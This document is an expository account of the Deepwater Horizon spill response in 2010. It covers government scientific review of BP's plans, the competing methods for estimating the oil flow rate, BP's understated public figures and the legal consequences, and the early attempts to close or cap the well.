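The advisors acted as devil's advocates, asking BP what could go wrong with each plan, however unlikely, and what it would do then. Chu had explained in the Atlantic interview that nobody knew the exact state of the well, so the planners had to think in probabilities and plan their response to unlikely events in advance. He traced this approach to the Energy Department's half century of work on nuclear weapons and reactors, where it tried as hard as it could to prevent any accidents.

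Unlike MMS, the advisors asked whether BP's assumptions about the well were right and what would happen if they were wrong. For example, they asked whether the blowout preventer, which leaned two degrees from vertical, could support the weight of another device on top. BP analyzed this with help from the laboratories and concluded that it could.

Layers of sand in the rock can stop a crack from spreading upward, so the government scientists on the Well Integrity Team checked how much sand there was around the well. According to Hickman and colleagues, there was probably too little to slow a crack much. The team therefore assumed in its advice to the government that nothing would stop a crack from reaching the sea floor.

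Worst-case questions are easy to ask but can take a long time to answer, so the method depended on the advisors choosing questions that might change what BP did. They did not always choose such questions.

### Looking through the steel

The laboratories' best-known contribution was a picture of the inside of the blowout preventer. BP needed to know how far the rams had closed, but the device had no instruments to show this. Engineers guessed at the conditions inside from clues such as the oil's flow rate, according to the New York Times article *Regulators failed to address risks in oil rig fail-safe device* (2010). Chu later told Discover magazine that remote oil operations have very few instruments to show which valves are open after something goes wrong.

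Chu suggested using gamma rays, which he knew from his experiments on radioactive decay as a graduate student. The method works like a dental X-ray. A radioactive source on one side of an object sends rays through it, and a detector on the other side records what gets through. Thicker metal blocks more of the rays and leaves a shadow. Imaging steel requires rays of much higher energy than imaging teeth, and even these can penetrate only several inches of steel. The source used at Macondo was cobalt-60. Chu at first said the laboratories had supplied it, but The Atlantic added a correction that BP had obtained it elsewhere. Scott Watson, an expert in gamma-ray imaging at Los Alamos, helped with the work.

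The idea at first drew snickers and jokes about the Incredible Hulk, a comic-book character who gets his strength from gamma rays, but the technique worked, according to a press report quoted in Gawker's *Energy Secretary Nerd Wins Respect Of BP Jocks*. BP staff told the Energy Department that the images broke the depth record for underwater radiography by more than 4,000 feet.

On 13 May a spokesman for the Unified Area Command said the scan had confirmed that some of the valves had closed and were restricting the flow, which could make the leak easier to stop. Van Ryan (2010) reported his statement in *Fixing the Deepwater Horizon Leaks*, written for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade body. The images also suggested that the blind shear ram, which was meant to seal the well, had closed at least partway.

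The images were good, but their value is less clear. Scientific American wrote that the imaging "did the trick". A writer for Salon (2010) complained, reasonably, that Chu had said very little about what BP had achieved with it. BP had stopped trying to close the blowout preventer on 5 May and had concluded by 7 May that the blind shear ram was partly closed. The scan therefore confirmed what BP already believed and came too late to help close the rams. Knowing that the partly closed rams were obstructing the oil was still useful, because the junk shot relied on debris catching on such obstructions.

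The laboratories did other diagnostic work that attracted less attention. They calculated how strong the damaged riser was and whether the kink would hold if the flow through it changed. They also looked for ways to measure pressure in the blowout preventer without opening it.

### A good suggestion and a frozen gauge

The advisors also proposed ideas of their own, with mixed results. Garwin suggested one of the best on 12 May, his first day in Houston, which was to draw oil out through the blowout preventer's choke and kill lines. BP needed those lines for the top kill, so it waited until the top kill had failed before it began fitting out a ship, the Q4000, to collect the oil. Running at its maximum rate from 16 June to 15 July, the Q4000 would have kept about 290,000 barrels out of the sea.

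In June the advisors wanted pressure readings from inside the top hat. Some laboratory staff in Houston doubted the readings would be very useful, because this loose cap did not seal. An MMS official also pointed out that a gauge could take up the backup port for injecting methanol.

Because the advisors insisted, BP installed a dial gauge, which a remotely operated vehicle had to read by camera. When that gauge failed, BP installed a second one and tethered it to a vehicle that transmitted the readings and could do little else for several days.

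On 15 June lightning struck the ship Discoverer Enterprise and stopped it from collecting oil for more than an hour. This should have made the pressure in the cap rise sharply, but the gauge hardly moved. Its earlier readings had probably been meaningless. A senior official told commission staff that teams at three national laboratories had been trying to interpret a gauge that was likely clogged with hydrates and stuck in one position.

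Several of the on-site scientists gave this as an example of a wider problem. They thought the advisors had been very helpful in assessing BP's proposals, but the advisors' own ideas sometimes took a great deal of work to rule out. Pursuing those ideas strained the on-site team's relationship with BP's engineers. The advisors worked elsewhere and did not have to make requests, such as for the use of an underwater vehicle, to the engineers in person.

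### Getting data from BP

The reviewers depended on BP for nearly everything they knew about the well. BP gave them information when they asked but did not volunteer it, so they had to know that a measurement or document existed before they could ask for it. Scientists new to oil wells often would not have known what to ask for.

The government's own arrangements made this worse. The laboratory scientists were teaching themselves about wells on the eighteenth floor of BP's headquarters, while the MMS staff, who knew more about wells than anyone else in the government, worked on the third floor with McNutt and the Coast Guard. One MMS employee who was in Houston from late April to early July told commission staff that he had never dealt with the laboratory team and had no idea what it was working on.

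In mid-June, about eight weeks after the blowout, the government set up a process for sending BP formal requests for information and action. The Well Integrity Team's experience suggests that access was much better after that. Hickman and colleagues credit the team's success partly to "excellent access to company data, analyses, and mitigation plans". They also mention that clear rules for requests limited the disruption to BP, and that government scientists worked at BP's headquarters, where they could check important observations themselves. In July, Flemings reexamined BP's seismic data, well measurements and computer models with the company's experts.

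This account is consistent with the earlier complaints. The Well Integrity Team was formed at about the time the formal process began, so its members, unlike the scientists who arrived in May, never worked under the old arrangement. They were also specialists in rocks and reservoirs who knew what to ask for, which the earlier scientists were not.

BP still controlled who else could see the data. It told the team how easily oil flowed through the reservoir rock and how much the reservoir held, but Hickman and colleagues could not publish these proprietary figures even in 2012. On 15 July BP warned in an email that the readings from the closed well were "market sensitive" and that sharing them could lead to insider trading. Recipients could pass on information about the test only if the procedure strictly required it.

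Chu's department published some of the evidence on its website: raw pressure readings from the blowout preventer, the amounts of oil BP had collected, and diagrams of the equipment. In a press release reposted by eNews Park Forest, Chu said that independent scientists and engineers should be able to review the information and reach their own conclusions.

### Advice from BP's rivals

Other oil companies had the deepwater experience that the government lacked, and BP had turned to them first. Shell, Exxon, Chevron and Anadarko helped with the attempts to close the blowout preventer in April. In early May, BP held a meeting of at least 35 people, including academics and staff from competitors and all four of the world's specialist well-control companies. The government began consulting the competitors more often in mid-to-late June.

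The science team usually worked by conference call, with thirty or more people and sometimes BP on the line. One industry participant told commission staff that the calls were fairly disorganized, with no agenda and people talking over one another. He was embarrassed to find out that he had been speaking to Chu at one point without realizing it.

The companies worried about the legal consequences of giving advice on someone else's well, which may have made them more cautious. The same participant said he rarely saw data that was not public, so he had to give opinions about a damaged well without knowing much of what BP and the government knew about it.

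BP thought its competitors had a conflict of interest, and some officials agreed and took the competitors' advice "with a grain of salt". A rival might benefit from BP's troubles, but Salazar had already stopped new drilling applications for a safety review, so every company that drilled in the Gulf had something to lose from a longer spill. A company that feared being sued might also have exaggerated an operation's risks, since nobody would blame it for advising caution.

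On 13 July, BP's competitors Exxon and Shell raised risks of closing the well that neither BP nor the government had considered. Government staff told the commission they found the industry's advice helpful. Both the advisors and the industry participants thought this advice would have been more useful if the government had dealt with problems such as legal liability and access to data before an emergency.

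### Whether the review slowed the work

Paul Tooms, BP's vice president of engineering, was frustrated with the science team. He told commission staff that theoretical scientists think about risk differently from engineers, that BP already knew how to manage risk, and that the team had slowed the effort to contain the oil.

Government officials replied that BP had not been considering what could go wrong. A senior official described BP's attitude before the closer review as "hope for the best, plan for the best, expect the best". One of the advisors said BP had not consistently considered worst cases. Officials were also unimpressed by the appeal to BP's expertise in managing risk, since its well had just blown out.

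BP's record in May and June supports the officials on several points. It had a plan for removing hydrates from the cofferdam once it was in place, but none for hydrates that formed on the way there. It then twice underestimated how much oil its ships needed to handle. On 1 June Doug Suttles expected a vessel with a capacity of 15,000 barrels a day to collect the "vast majority" of the oil. When that proved wrong, BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, made a similar prediction for the next vessel, and he was wrong too. The government had also underestimated the flow.

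The official's remark was still unfair to BP in one respect, because the company prepared plenty of spare equipment. It built seven versions of the top hat to fit different connections and kept several teams working on alternative methods at once. BP was good at preparing backups but weaker at examining how a device might fail, which is where the advisors' questions helped most.

Robert Dudley, who led BP's response in the Gulf, praised Chu's questioning, saying that he could "ask probing questions about pressure variants and burst steel casing", according to Physics Today's *Energy secretary takes a commanding role to staunch oil spill* (2010). Dudley had good reason to be polite about a cabinet secretary in the middle of the crisis, so his praise is weaker evidence than Tooms's criticism. The officials' most favorable assessment came from McNutt, Chu and colleagues (2012), who concluded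 in *Applications of science and engineering to quantify and control the Deepwater Horizon* that the scientists' work had made BP's proposals more transparent and given the government confidence that it had thoroughly vetted them. That assessment has a similar weakness, because McNutt, Chu and Hunter, who also co-wrote the paper, had run the review and were judging their own work.

Tooms's complaint has support from within the government. The on-site scientists who described the frozen gauge had no reason to defend BP. The advisors also came close to a serious mistake on 15 July, when they agreed that the newly closed well was leaking underground and that BP should reopen it. The well was sound, and another government scientist's calculations that night helped to change their minds.

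The delays that can be traced directly to the review totaled less than a week of the 86-day spill. The government appears to have held up the installation of the capping stack for a few days while it studied the risks, and it postponed the test of the closed well by 24 hours. Each extra day could still add tens of thousands of barrels of oil, but the delays gave the government time to plan how it would detect an underground leak before one became uncontrollable.

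The blog Bud's Offshore Energy argues that BP would probably have killed the well on 28 May if Chu had not stopped the top kill over the objections of BP's engineers, and that his decision prolonged the spill by 48 days. Scientific American also reported that Chu ended the operation because he feared an underground blowout. But government advisors and BP executives told commission staff that the two sides had agreed to stop after the third attempt failed. Those executives included Tooms, who had more reason than most to blame Chu.

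## Measuring how much oil was escaping

For most of May 2010, the official estimate of the leak was 5,000 barrels a day. In August, the government's scientists concluded that the well had been leaking about 62,000 barrels a day at the start of the spill and about 53,000 just before BP closed it.

The flow rate mattered for most decisions about the repair. BP needed it to decide how fast to pump mud into the well and how many ships to send to collect the oil. Frank Shaffer, a government researcher who helped measure the leak, also said that the right dose of dispersant at the sea floor was proportional to the flow, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology.

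### The official estimates

| Announced in 2010 | Barrels a day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Up to 1,000 | A figure from BP |
| 28 April | 5,000 | One scientist's visual estimate |
| 27 May | 12,000–19,000, or up to 25,000 by one method | Oil slick, video and collected oil |
| 10 June | 20,000–40,000 | More video |
| 15 June | 35,000–60,000 | Video, sonar, collected oil and pressure in the top hat |
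| 2 August | 62,000, falling to 53,000 | Pressure in the capping stack and models of the reservoir |

BP apparently supplied the 1,000-barrel figure without supporting documents. *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, a draft staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, traces the 5,000-barrel figure to an unsolicited one-page document. A scientist at NOAA, the federal ocean and weather agency, emailed it to Rear Admiral Landry's scientific coordinator on 26 April.

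The scientist had judged by eye how fast oil was leaving the broken end of the riser. He assumed a hole 40 centimeters across, a speed of 15 centimeters per second and a mixture that was half oil, which works out at about 5,100 barrels a day. He thought the speed could be anywhere from 7 to 30 centimeters per second, which would give a flow of 2,400 to 10,200 barrels a day. He also left out the leak at the kink.

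He called his estimate "very rough" and meant it as a warning that far more than 1,000 barrels a day was escaping. Landry announced it two days later without explaining where it came from, and it remained the official figure for a month. Reporters guessed that NOAA had calculated it from the size of the slick.

Officials were using much higher figures for planning. On 23 April the Coast Guard and NOAA received a worst-case estimate of 64,000 to 110,000 barrels a day, and by early May BP was giving them a worst case of 60,000. Responders told commission staff that they had prepared for the worst case all along and that the low estimates had not affected the cleanup. But they never told the public what the worst case was. Staff also heard that the White House's Office of Management and Budget had refused NOAA's request to publish its worst-case models.

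On 19 May, after outside scientists publicly challenged the official figure, Admiral Allen's command set up the Flow Rate Technical Group. Its members came from federal agencies and universities, and McNutt led it from 23 May. BP's only role was to supply data.

The group's first estimate, published on 27 May, was 12,000 to 19,000 barrels a day. This was still far too low, partly because the group published only the range consistent with all three of its methods, so the weakest method set the upper limit. The video team's own range of 12,000 to 25,000 consisted of its members' minimum estimates. Some members had also calculated maximums, several above 50,000, but the group left these out because it considered them unreliable. The announcement called the video range a "lower bound" but did not indicate how high the flow might be.

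### From daily rates to 4.9 million barrels

The August estimate put the flow at 62,200 barrels a day at the start and 52,700 at the end. If the flow fell steadily between those rates, the average was 57,450. The Congressional Research Service's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* gives the length of the leak as 84 days, which would make the total 4.83 million barrels. Counting the 86 days from the explosion to the closing of the well would make it 4.94 million.

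The official total for oil that left the well was 4,928,100 barrels, including roughly 800,000 that BP's ships collected. The Interior Department's *U.S. Scientific Teams Refine Estimates of Oil Flow from BP's Well* (2010) put the uncertainty at about 10 percent, so the true total could have been between 4.4 and 5.4 million barrels.

### How the methods worked

The table compares the main estimates with a flow of 60,000 barrels a day, the rate for late May that the government later defended in court.

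| Method | Estimated oil flow, barrels a day | Share of 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the slick, Flow Rate Technical Group | 12,600–21,500 | 21–36% |
| Oil collected from the riser | At least 11,000 | At least 18% |
| Video, Flow Rate Technical Group | 25,000–30,000 | 42–50% |
| Video, Steven Wereley | About 50,000 | 83% |
| Sonar, Woods Hole | 57,000 | 95% |
| Pressure in the top hat, Chu's team | About 60,000 | 100% |

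To estimate a leak's flow rate from its slick, scientists multiply the slick's area by its thickness, add the oil that has evaporated or that crews have removed, and divide by the number of days since the leak began. The thickness is hard to judge from the air. On 27 April, John Amos of SkyTruth, a group that studies satellite images, estimated the flow at 5,000 to 20,000 barrels a day, assuming that most of the slick was a thousandth of a millimeter thick. Ian MacDonald, an oceanographer at Florida State University, used a standard scale that relates an oil film's color to its thickness and estimated 26,500 barrels a day.

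The Flow Rate Technical Group had better equipment, an airborne NASA sensor called AVIRIS. According to the Interior Department's *Flow Rate Group Provides Preliminary Best Estimate Of Oil Flowing* (2010), the group estimated that 130,000 to 270,000 barrels were on the surface on 17 May. But the aircraft could cover only part of the slick in a day, and no airborne sensor could detect oil that had stayed in deep water. McNutt, Camilli and colleagues (2012), in *Review of flow rate estimates of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill*, concluded that just over two million barrels never left the deep sea.

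The collection data gave a minimum that was hard to dispute. On 25 May BP's tube in the end of the riser was collecting 8,000 barrels a day, measured by a meter that a third party had checked. The group added 10 percent for oil escaping around the tube and a further allowance for the leak at the kink, which brought the total to at least 11,000 barrels a day, more than twice the official figure.

#### Video of the leak

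Scientists can calculate the flow of oil in a jet by multiplying the jet's cross-sectional area by its speed and by the fraction of the jet that is oil. They find the speed from video by tracking recognizable swirls from one frame to the next.

BP released 30 seconds of video from the end of the riser on 12 May, and within a day at least three scientists had used it to challenge the official figure. Steven Wereley, a mechanical engineer at Purdue University who had co-written a book on the technique he used, calculated that about 72,000 barrels a day of oil and gas were coming out. Timothy Crone of Columbia University estimated 50,000 to 100,000, and Eugene Chiang, an astrophysicist at Berkeley, estimated 20,000 to 100,000. BP told National Public Radio that there was no way to estimate the flow accurately.

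BP released video of the kink on 18 May, along with an initial estimate that half the mixture was oil. The next day Wereley told Congress that the kink was leaking another 25,000 barrels of oil and gas a day. By BP's estimate of the oil share, the combined flow included nearly 50,000 barrels of oil a day. In his slides, *Oil Flow Rate Analysis* (2010), Wereley asked for "More transparency from BP!" and for better footage, because the clips he had were compressed screen captures.

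Wereley then joined the Flow Rate Technical Group's video team, whose combined estimate was about half his own. In its final report, the group blamed the poor quality of the early video and the complicated shape of the flow. Better analysis could overcome much of this difficulty. In September 2010, Crone and his colleague Maya Tolstoy used video to estimate that 55,900 barrels a day had been escaping before BP cut the riser, not counting the leak at the kink.

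#### Sound

The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, a research center in Massachusetts, made the most accurate measurement of the leak itself. On 31 May a team led by Richard Camilli mounted two instruments on a remotely operated vehicle. One sent sound into the jet of oil and measured the jet's speed from the change in pitch of the echoes. The other, an imaging sonar, worked like medical ultrasound and produced pictures of the jet's cross-section. Unlike a camera, the sonar could detect the far side of the jet through the oil.

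The team had a preliminary answer within hours, but it covered oil and gas together. To work out how much was oil, the team needed a sample of the fluid from inside the well. Camilli had brought a suitable sampler, but BP refused to let him use it, according to the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Up From the Seafloor Came a Bubbling Brew*. The Coast Guard and McNutt intervened, and Camilli returned on 20 June to collect the sample.

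In the meantime the government published his result only as a volume flow rate of 0.12 to 0.23 cubic meters per second. Commission staff converted this to 65,000 to 125,000 barrels a day of oil and gas, and thought the unfamiliar units had kept it out of the news. PBS did cover it, though, reporting that McNutt said the result could mean up to 50,000 barrels of oil a day but was unlikely to mean more than 40,000. She also considered her own group's lower estimates more credible, according to Inside Science News Service's *Estimating How Much Oil The Gulf Spill Released* (2010).

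The sample showed that oil made up 43.7 percent of the mixture. That share would have had to be less than a third for the top of Camilli's range to mean only 40,000 barrels of oil a day. In *Testimony to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, Camilli (2010) put the flow on 31 May at 59,000 barrels a day, which his team later revised to 57,000, plus or minus 9,800.

#### Pressure

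The flow through an opening of known size can be calculated from the pressure driving it. In June, Chu's team applied this to the top hat. The team combined pressure readings with the amount of oil collected and a guess at how much was escaping, and arrived at about 60,000 barrels a day. This figure became the upper end of the official range on 15 June, and the Flow Rate Technical Group supplied the lower end.

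Commission staff credited the pressure readings for the accuracy of that upper figure. But the readings probably came from the gauge that officials later thought hydrates had blocked, in which case the team was partly lucky.

The capping stack gave much better readings. On 14 July oil could leave the stack only through an opening in its kill line, and the pressure there implied a flow of 52,700 barrels a day. After BP closed the stack, the pressure was about 2,000 psi lower than expected. The scientists took this as a sign that the reservoir had lost pressure during the spill, and used a model to estimate that 62,200 barrels had escaped on the first day.

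The Interior Department's *Scientific Teams Complete Peer-Reviewed Assessment of Oil Flow Rate Methodologies* (2011) ranked sound as the most accurate technique and video as the quickest. It also recommended better pressure gauges on future blowout preventers. The ranking could not test the August estimate because it used that estimate as its benchmark. Camilli's measurement was an independent check, since it used no pressure data, and it agreed with the August estimate to within a few percent. A team led by NOAA also got a very similar result from chemical measurements.

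### What BP knew and what it said

In May BP gave congressional investigators an internal document with an expected range of 5,000 to 40,000 barrels a day and a theoretical maximum of 60,000, rising to about 100,000 if the blowout preventer and wellhead came off. Ed Markey's office (2010) later pointed out that BP officials had also told members of Congress the flow could reach 60,000, with a middle estimate of 40,000, at a private briefing on 4 May hosted by Markey, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts.

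BP kept telling the government that its best estimate was 5,000 barrels a day, although this was at the very bottom of the company's own expected range. In a letter to a House committee on 24 May, BP suggested that the figure was the "most scientifically informed judgment" and that later estimates had been consistent with it.

Two days later BP began the top kill. Kurt Mix, a BP engineer who had worked on the flow estimates and the top kill, texted his supervisor that evening: "Too much flowrate – over 15,000." He and other engineers had already concluded that the operation was unlikely to work above that rate, according to the Justice Department's *Former BP Engineer Convicted for Obstruction of Justice*.

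BP agreed in November 2012 to plead guilty to 14 criminal charges, including 11 of manslaughter and one of obstructing Congress. According to the Justice Department's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Agrees to Plead Guilty to Felony Manslaughter*, BP admitted that David Rainey, a vice president and its second-highest representative in the Unified Command, had manipulated internal estimates to make the flow look smaller and had withheld data that contradicted the public figure. Meanwhile, BP's engineers were using more sophisticated methods and getting much higher estimates.

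A judge accepted the plea in January 2013 and imposed $4 billion in fines and penalties for all the charges. The sentence also required BP to hire an ethics monitor to make it more candid with the government, according to the Justice Department's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*. In the later civil trial, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana wrote that there was "no dispute that BP lied" about the flow, but it found no proof that the lies had delayed capping the well.

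The prosecutions of individuals were much less successful. Prosecutors accused Rainey of devising calculations to match the existing estimate of 5,000 barrels a day, and of lying about this to investigators in 2011. His lawyers argued that he had made an honest estimate with too little information for an accurate one. In June 2015 a jury acquitted him of making false statements, and the judge said he agreed with the verdict, according to CBS News' *Ex-BP exec David Rainey not guilty of lying in oil spill*. Earlier that week the judge had dismissed the charge of obstructing Congress, partly because the defense could not compel members of Congress to testify, so the jury never ruled on the offense that BP had admitted committing through Rainey.

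Mix was prosecuted for deleting more than 300 text messages with his supervisor, including the one about the flow rate. He deleted them in October 2010, after learning that BP's lawyers were about to have his files collected. In December 2013, a jury convicted him on one count of obstruction of justice and acquitted him on another. A judge overturned the conviction because the jury's forewoman had told the other jurors that something she had heard outside the trial supported her view that he was guilty. In November 2015, Mix pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor computer offense and received six months' probation, and prosecutors dropped the felony case.

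### The price of a barrel

By 2010, inflation adjustments had raised the Clean Water Act's maximum civil penalty from $1,000 to $1,100 a barrel, and from $3,000 to $4,300 a barrel in cases of gross negligence. The court eventually ruled that 3.19 million barrels had entered the Gulf and that BP had been grossly negligent, which made the maximum penalty about $13.7 billion. Without the finding of gross negligence, it would have been about $3.5 billion.

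At the maximum penalty of $4,300 a barrel, each additional 1,000 barrels a day over the 86 days could have cost BP another $370 million. A spill of 5,000 barrels a day would have carried a maximum penalty of about $1.8 billion, nearly $12 billion less than the maximum BP eventually faced. BP also had its share price to consider, and it paid $525 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had misled investors. These incentives don't prove why anyone at BP gave a low figure.

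The judge could set the penalty below the maximum based on factors such as BP's efforts to limit the damage. In 2015, before he chose an amount, BP agreed to pay a civil penalty of $5.5 billion, or about $1,700 a barrel, as part of a larger settlement with the federal government and the Gulf states.

### Why the court's figure is lower

The scientists' figure of 4.9 million barrels covers all the oil that left the well. The court's figure of 3.19 million excludes 810,000 barrels that BP collected before they touched seawater, because both sides agreed that BP should not pay a penalty for them. With those barrels included, the court's total was 4.0 million, still almost a fifth below the scientists' figure.

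The rest of the gap comes from a dispute between experts, with the government arguing for 5.0 million barrels and BP for 3.26 million. BP's expert Martin Blunt calculated his estimate by multiplying the volume of oil connected to the well, the fall in the reservoir's pressure, and the compressibility of the rock and fluids. As the pressure drops, the rock and fluids expand or contract, which pushes oil out. The more compressible they are, the more oil a given fall in pressure pushes out.

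Blunt used a rock compressibility of 6.35 millionths per psi, based on laboratory tests. The government used 12, which BP itself had called the "most likely" value during the spill. The government objected that 21 of the 44 rock samples had been too fragile to test and that BP's figure rested on only three of the strongest. Using 12 with Blunt's other figures of 112 million barrels and 1,367 psi would add nearly 0.9 million barrels to his estimate, about half the gap between the two sides' estimates.

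BP and the government also disagreed about the early weeks. BP argued that cement, the blowout preventer and the kinked riser held back the oil at first and wore away over at least 35 days. By its account, the flow was only 25,000 to 35,000 barrels a day in mid-May and about 45,000 at the end. The government argued that these obstructions were mostly gone within days. Camilli's measurement supports the government's account, since it showed a higher flow on 31 May than BP estimated for any time, but it could not show what happened in the first 40 days.

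The judge wrote that there was no way to know the volume precisely and that each side had exposed weaknesses in the other's evidence. He chose 4.0 million barrels, close to the midpoint between the two sides' figures, "after weighing all of the evidence" but did not explain how he reached that number. The scientists' 4.9 million is the better estimate of what left the well because several independent methods support it. The court's 3.19 million was the volume for which BP could be fined.

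### The measurement BP put on hold

BP could have had a good measurement in the first week of May. On 1 May it asked Woods Hole to help find out what was happening inside the blowout preventer. According to Camilli's *Testimony on Acoustic Technology for Determining Oil Spill Size*, he and his colleague Andy Bowen sent BP a proposal on 4 May to measure the flow with the same two types of instrument they later used. BP replied favorably at 3 a.m. the next day and asked how to fit the equipment to a remotely operated vehicle, but on 6 May it put the project on hold because the cofferdam was ready early.

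The measurement would have taken little time. The current profiler needed to face the jet for only tens of minutes, and when the Coast Guard asked Camilli for help on 21 May, he had his team and equipment in New Orleans within 48 hours. Even if the work had delayed the cofferdam by a full day and the cofferdam had then worked perfectly, the delay would have reduced the oil collected by at most 15,000 barrels, the daily capacity of the ship above it.

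BP had a reasonable excuse for putting Camilli's measurement on hold on 6 May, because vehicles and space around the well were scarce and the cofferdam might have caught much of the oil. That excuse ended when the cofferdam failed on 7 May, but as of 19 May Camilli had heard nothing more from BP. The government had the legal power to order the measurement but did not try to arrange one until 21 May. BP refused to let the team board the ship it needed until the Coast Guard and McNutt intervened, and the top kill then took priority. Camilli took his readings 25 days after BP had put them on hold.

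He had originally hoped to get within a factor of two of the true flow. The true flow was about 60,000 barrels a day, so even an estimate of half that would have been six times the official figure and twice the limit that Mix and his colleagues had set for the top kill.

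## Early repairs and oil collection, run in parallel

BP worked simultaneously on many ways to stop or collect the oil, so it usually had another device ready soon after one failed. But its teams needed many of the same ships, underwater vehicles and pipes. At the end of June, BP was still collecting less than half of the oil.

### Separate teams and a blank check

Within a week of the explosion, BP had teams working on closing the blowout preventer, drilling relief wells, planning a top kill and capping the well. Other teams worked on collecting the oil, either with devices that BP could build in days or with a larger system meant to run for six months. Each team had a BP manager in charge and members from inside and outside the company, according to the timeline agreed for trial in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana.

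Money was not a constraint. A well-control contractor told staff of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill that when a team couldn't jump the line at a machine shop, "they bought the machine shop". MMS officials also said that BP would buy whatever a team needed, including ships. The court found that BP spent more than $1.6 billion on controlling the well and collecting oil at the source.

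BP also held "peer assists", reviews in which people from inside and outside the company looked for risks in a project. The trial timeline lists one on the top kill, two on ways of capping the well, one on the relief well and one on removing the blowout preventer. It lists none for the cofferdam, although many outside experts expected hydrates to make it fail. BP held the top-kill review on 6 May, the same day it began lowering the cofferdam.

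Parallel work saved a great deal of time. BP's *Deepwater Horizon Containment and Response* (2013), a report dated September 2010, states that the company built and installed a set of valves and pipes on the sea floor in two weeks instead of the usual 18 to 24 months, and that the long-term collection system took about eight weeks instead of three years or more. BP wrote the report for its regulator and had reason to stress its achievements, but the trial timeline supports the second figure. Construction of that system's first riser began on 15 May, and oil flowed through it on 12 July. Tyagi and colleagues, who criticized several of BP's technical choices, praised the decision to pursue independent strategies at the same time.

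Running these efforts in parallel crowded the site. At times 19 large vessels worked within 500 meters of the wellhead, some 25 feet apart or less. As many as 16 remotely operated vehicles worked below them at once, and their tethers could tangle. A busy deepwater site normally has about six. BP reported no accidents among the ships.

Some equipment could serve only one team at a time. BP had planned to drill a relief well with the Discoverer Enterprise but reassigned the ship to collecting oil. The top kill also tied up the choke and kill lines, which BP later used to collect oil.

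The relief wells were least affected by this competition because their rigs worked away from the wreckage. BP at first planned one shallow and one deep relief well, then switched to two deep ones on 24 April. The first rig, the Development Driller III, started drilling on 2 May, although planning a relief well normally takes many months. The Development Driller II started drilling the backup well on 16 May, a day after MMS approved its permit. Admiral Allen said at a briefing that by 18 June the two wells were 10,677 and 4,662 feet below the sea floor (Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council, 2010).

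### Closing the blowout preventer

The quickest way to stop the oil would have been to close the blowout preventer already on the well. A remotely operated vehicle could do this by plugging a hose into a panel on the device and pumping in hydraulic fluid, a procedure called a "hot stab". The vehicle could also trigger one of two emergency systems that should have closed the blind shear ram automatically. These were the "deadman", which responds when the blowout preventer loses its power, hydraulic and communication links to the rig, and the "autoshear", which responds when the upper part of the stack comes loose.

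The vehicles did not start until about 6 p.m. on 21 April. Billy Stringfellow, a Transocean superintendent, testified that BP had held them back for about 20 hours because it feared closing the well would cause an underground blowout. The fire on the rig may also have kept the ships away. On 22 April the vehicles cut electrical wires to imitate the conditions that trigger the deadman, cut a pin to set off the autoshear, and tried a hot stab on the blind shear ram.

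The next day the well appeared to have stopped leaking, and managers from BP, Transocean, Cameron and Wild Well Control agreed to take a "noninvasive approach". BP resumed the attempts on 25 April, after the vehicles found oil coming from the riser.

Several attempts targeted the middle pipe ram, which seals around drill pipe. Transocean had at some point rearranged the blowout preventer's hydraulics without properly recording the change. The panel that should have operated the middle pipe ram was connected to a ram used for pressure tests, which could not stop oil coming up the well. A Transocean representative took nearly ten days to realize this. Harry Thierens, the BP vice president who led the work, wrote in his notes: "I lost all faith in this BOP stack plumbing."

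BP was also trying other rams during those ten days, so the mistake did not waste all of that time. The middle pipe ram might not have stopped the spill anyway, because it could not close off the inside of a drill pipe. But oil and sand were wearing away the device's parts, so any delay made it harder to close. BP tried the middle pipe ram again on 5 May, and it failed.

By then BP had also tried the casing shear ram and both annular preventers. The annular preventers could not have sealed the well completely because drill pipe was in the way, but commission staff thought BP hoped they would at least reduce the flow. On 7 May the company concluded that the possibility of closing the blowout preventer had been "essentially exhausted".

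BP had one small success on 5 May, when it fitted a valve to the end of a drill pipe sticking out of the broken riser and closed the valve. This stopped oil coming out of the pipe, but the total leak did not shrink because oil could still escape elsewhere.

### The cofferdam

The cofferdam, an open-bottomed steel box, was meant to trap the oil leaking from the end of the riser so that a pipe could carry it up to the Discoverer Enterprise. BP had used cofferdams on shallow leaks after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita, and modified one of them for deep water in about ten days. Early reports had suggested that installing one could take four weeks.

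BP planned to deal with hydrates by pumping warm water down from the ship once the box was in place, but the hydrates plugged the outlet while the box was still being lowered, and it began to float. Richard Lynch, the BP vice president in charge, recalled engineers telling him that they had "lost the cofferdam". The engineers regained control of the box and moved it to a safe place on the sea floor. A government official said that Andy Inglis, BP's head of exploration and production, had remarked that the company couldn't have built a better hydrate collector if it had tried.

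BP had rated the box's chance of success as "Medium/High" and had said publicly that it would remove about 85 percent of the oil. The Discoverer Enterprise could process 15,000 barrels a day, so that prediction could be right only if the well was leaking less than about 17,600 barrels a day.

Doug Suttles told commission staff that nobody at BP believed at the time the flow was above 13,000 or 14,000 barrels a day. That is hard to reconcile with the middle estimate of 40,000 that BP gave members of Congress in a private briefing on 4 May.

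Tyagi and colleagues concluded that the cofferdam would have failed even without hydrates. Oil and gas would have entered the box faster than the ship could draw them off, until the box held enough to float. They estimated that it could trap about 8,400 cubic feet of fluid, or roughly 1,500 barrels. If inflow had exceeded outflow by 30,000 barrels a day, the box would have filled in a little over an hour.

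They suggested filling the box with methanol or synthetic drilling fluid before lowering it, and keeping it out of the plume on the way down. Both measures would have reduced the risk of hydrates. BP would also have needed vents to release the surplus oil and stop the box from floating. Its later top hat was smaller and had such vents.

### The riser insertion tube

BP's near-term collection team came up with the riser insertion tube on 8 May, the day after the cofferdam failed, and finished building it three days later. The crew pushed the four-inch-wide tube far enough into the broken end of the riser to draw up oil and gas without seawater, which prevented hydrates from forming. After two days of attempts and some modifications, the tube began sending oil to the Discoverer Enterprise on 16 May.

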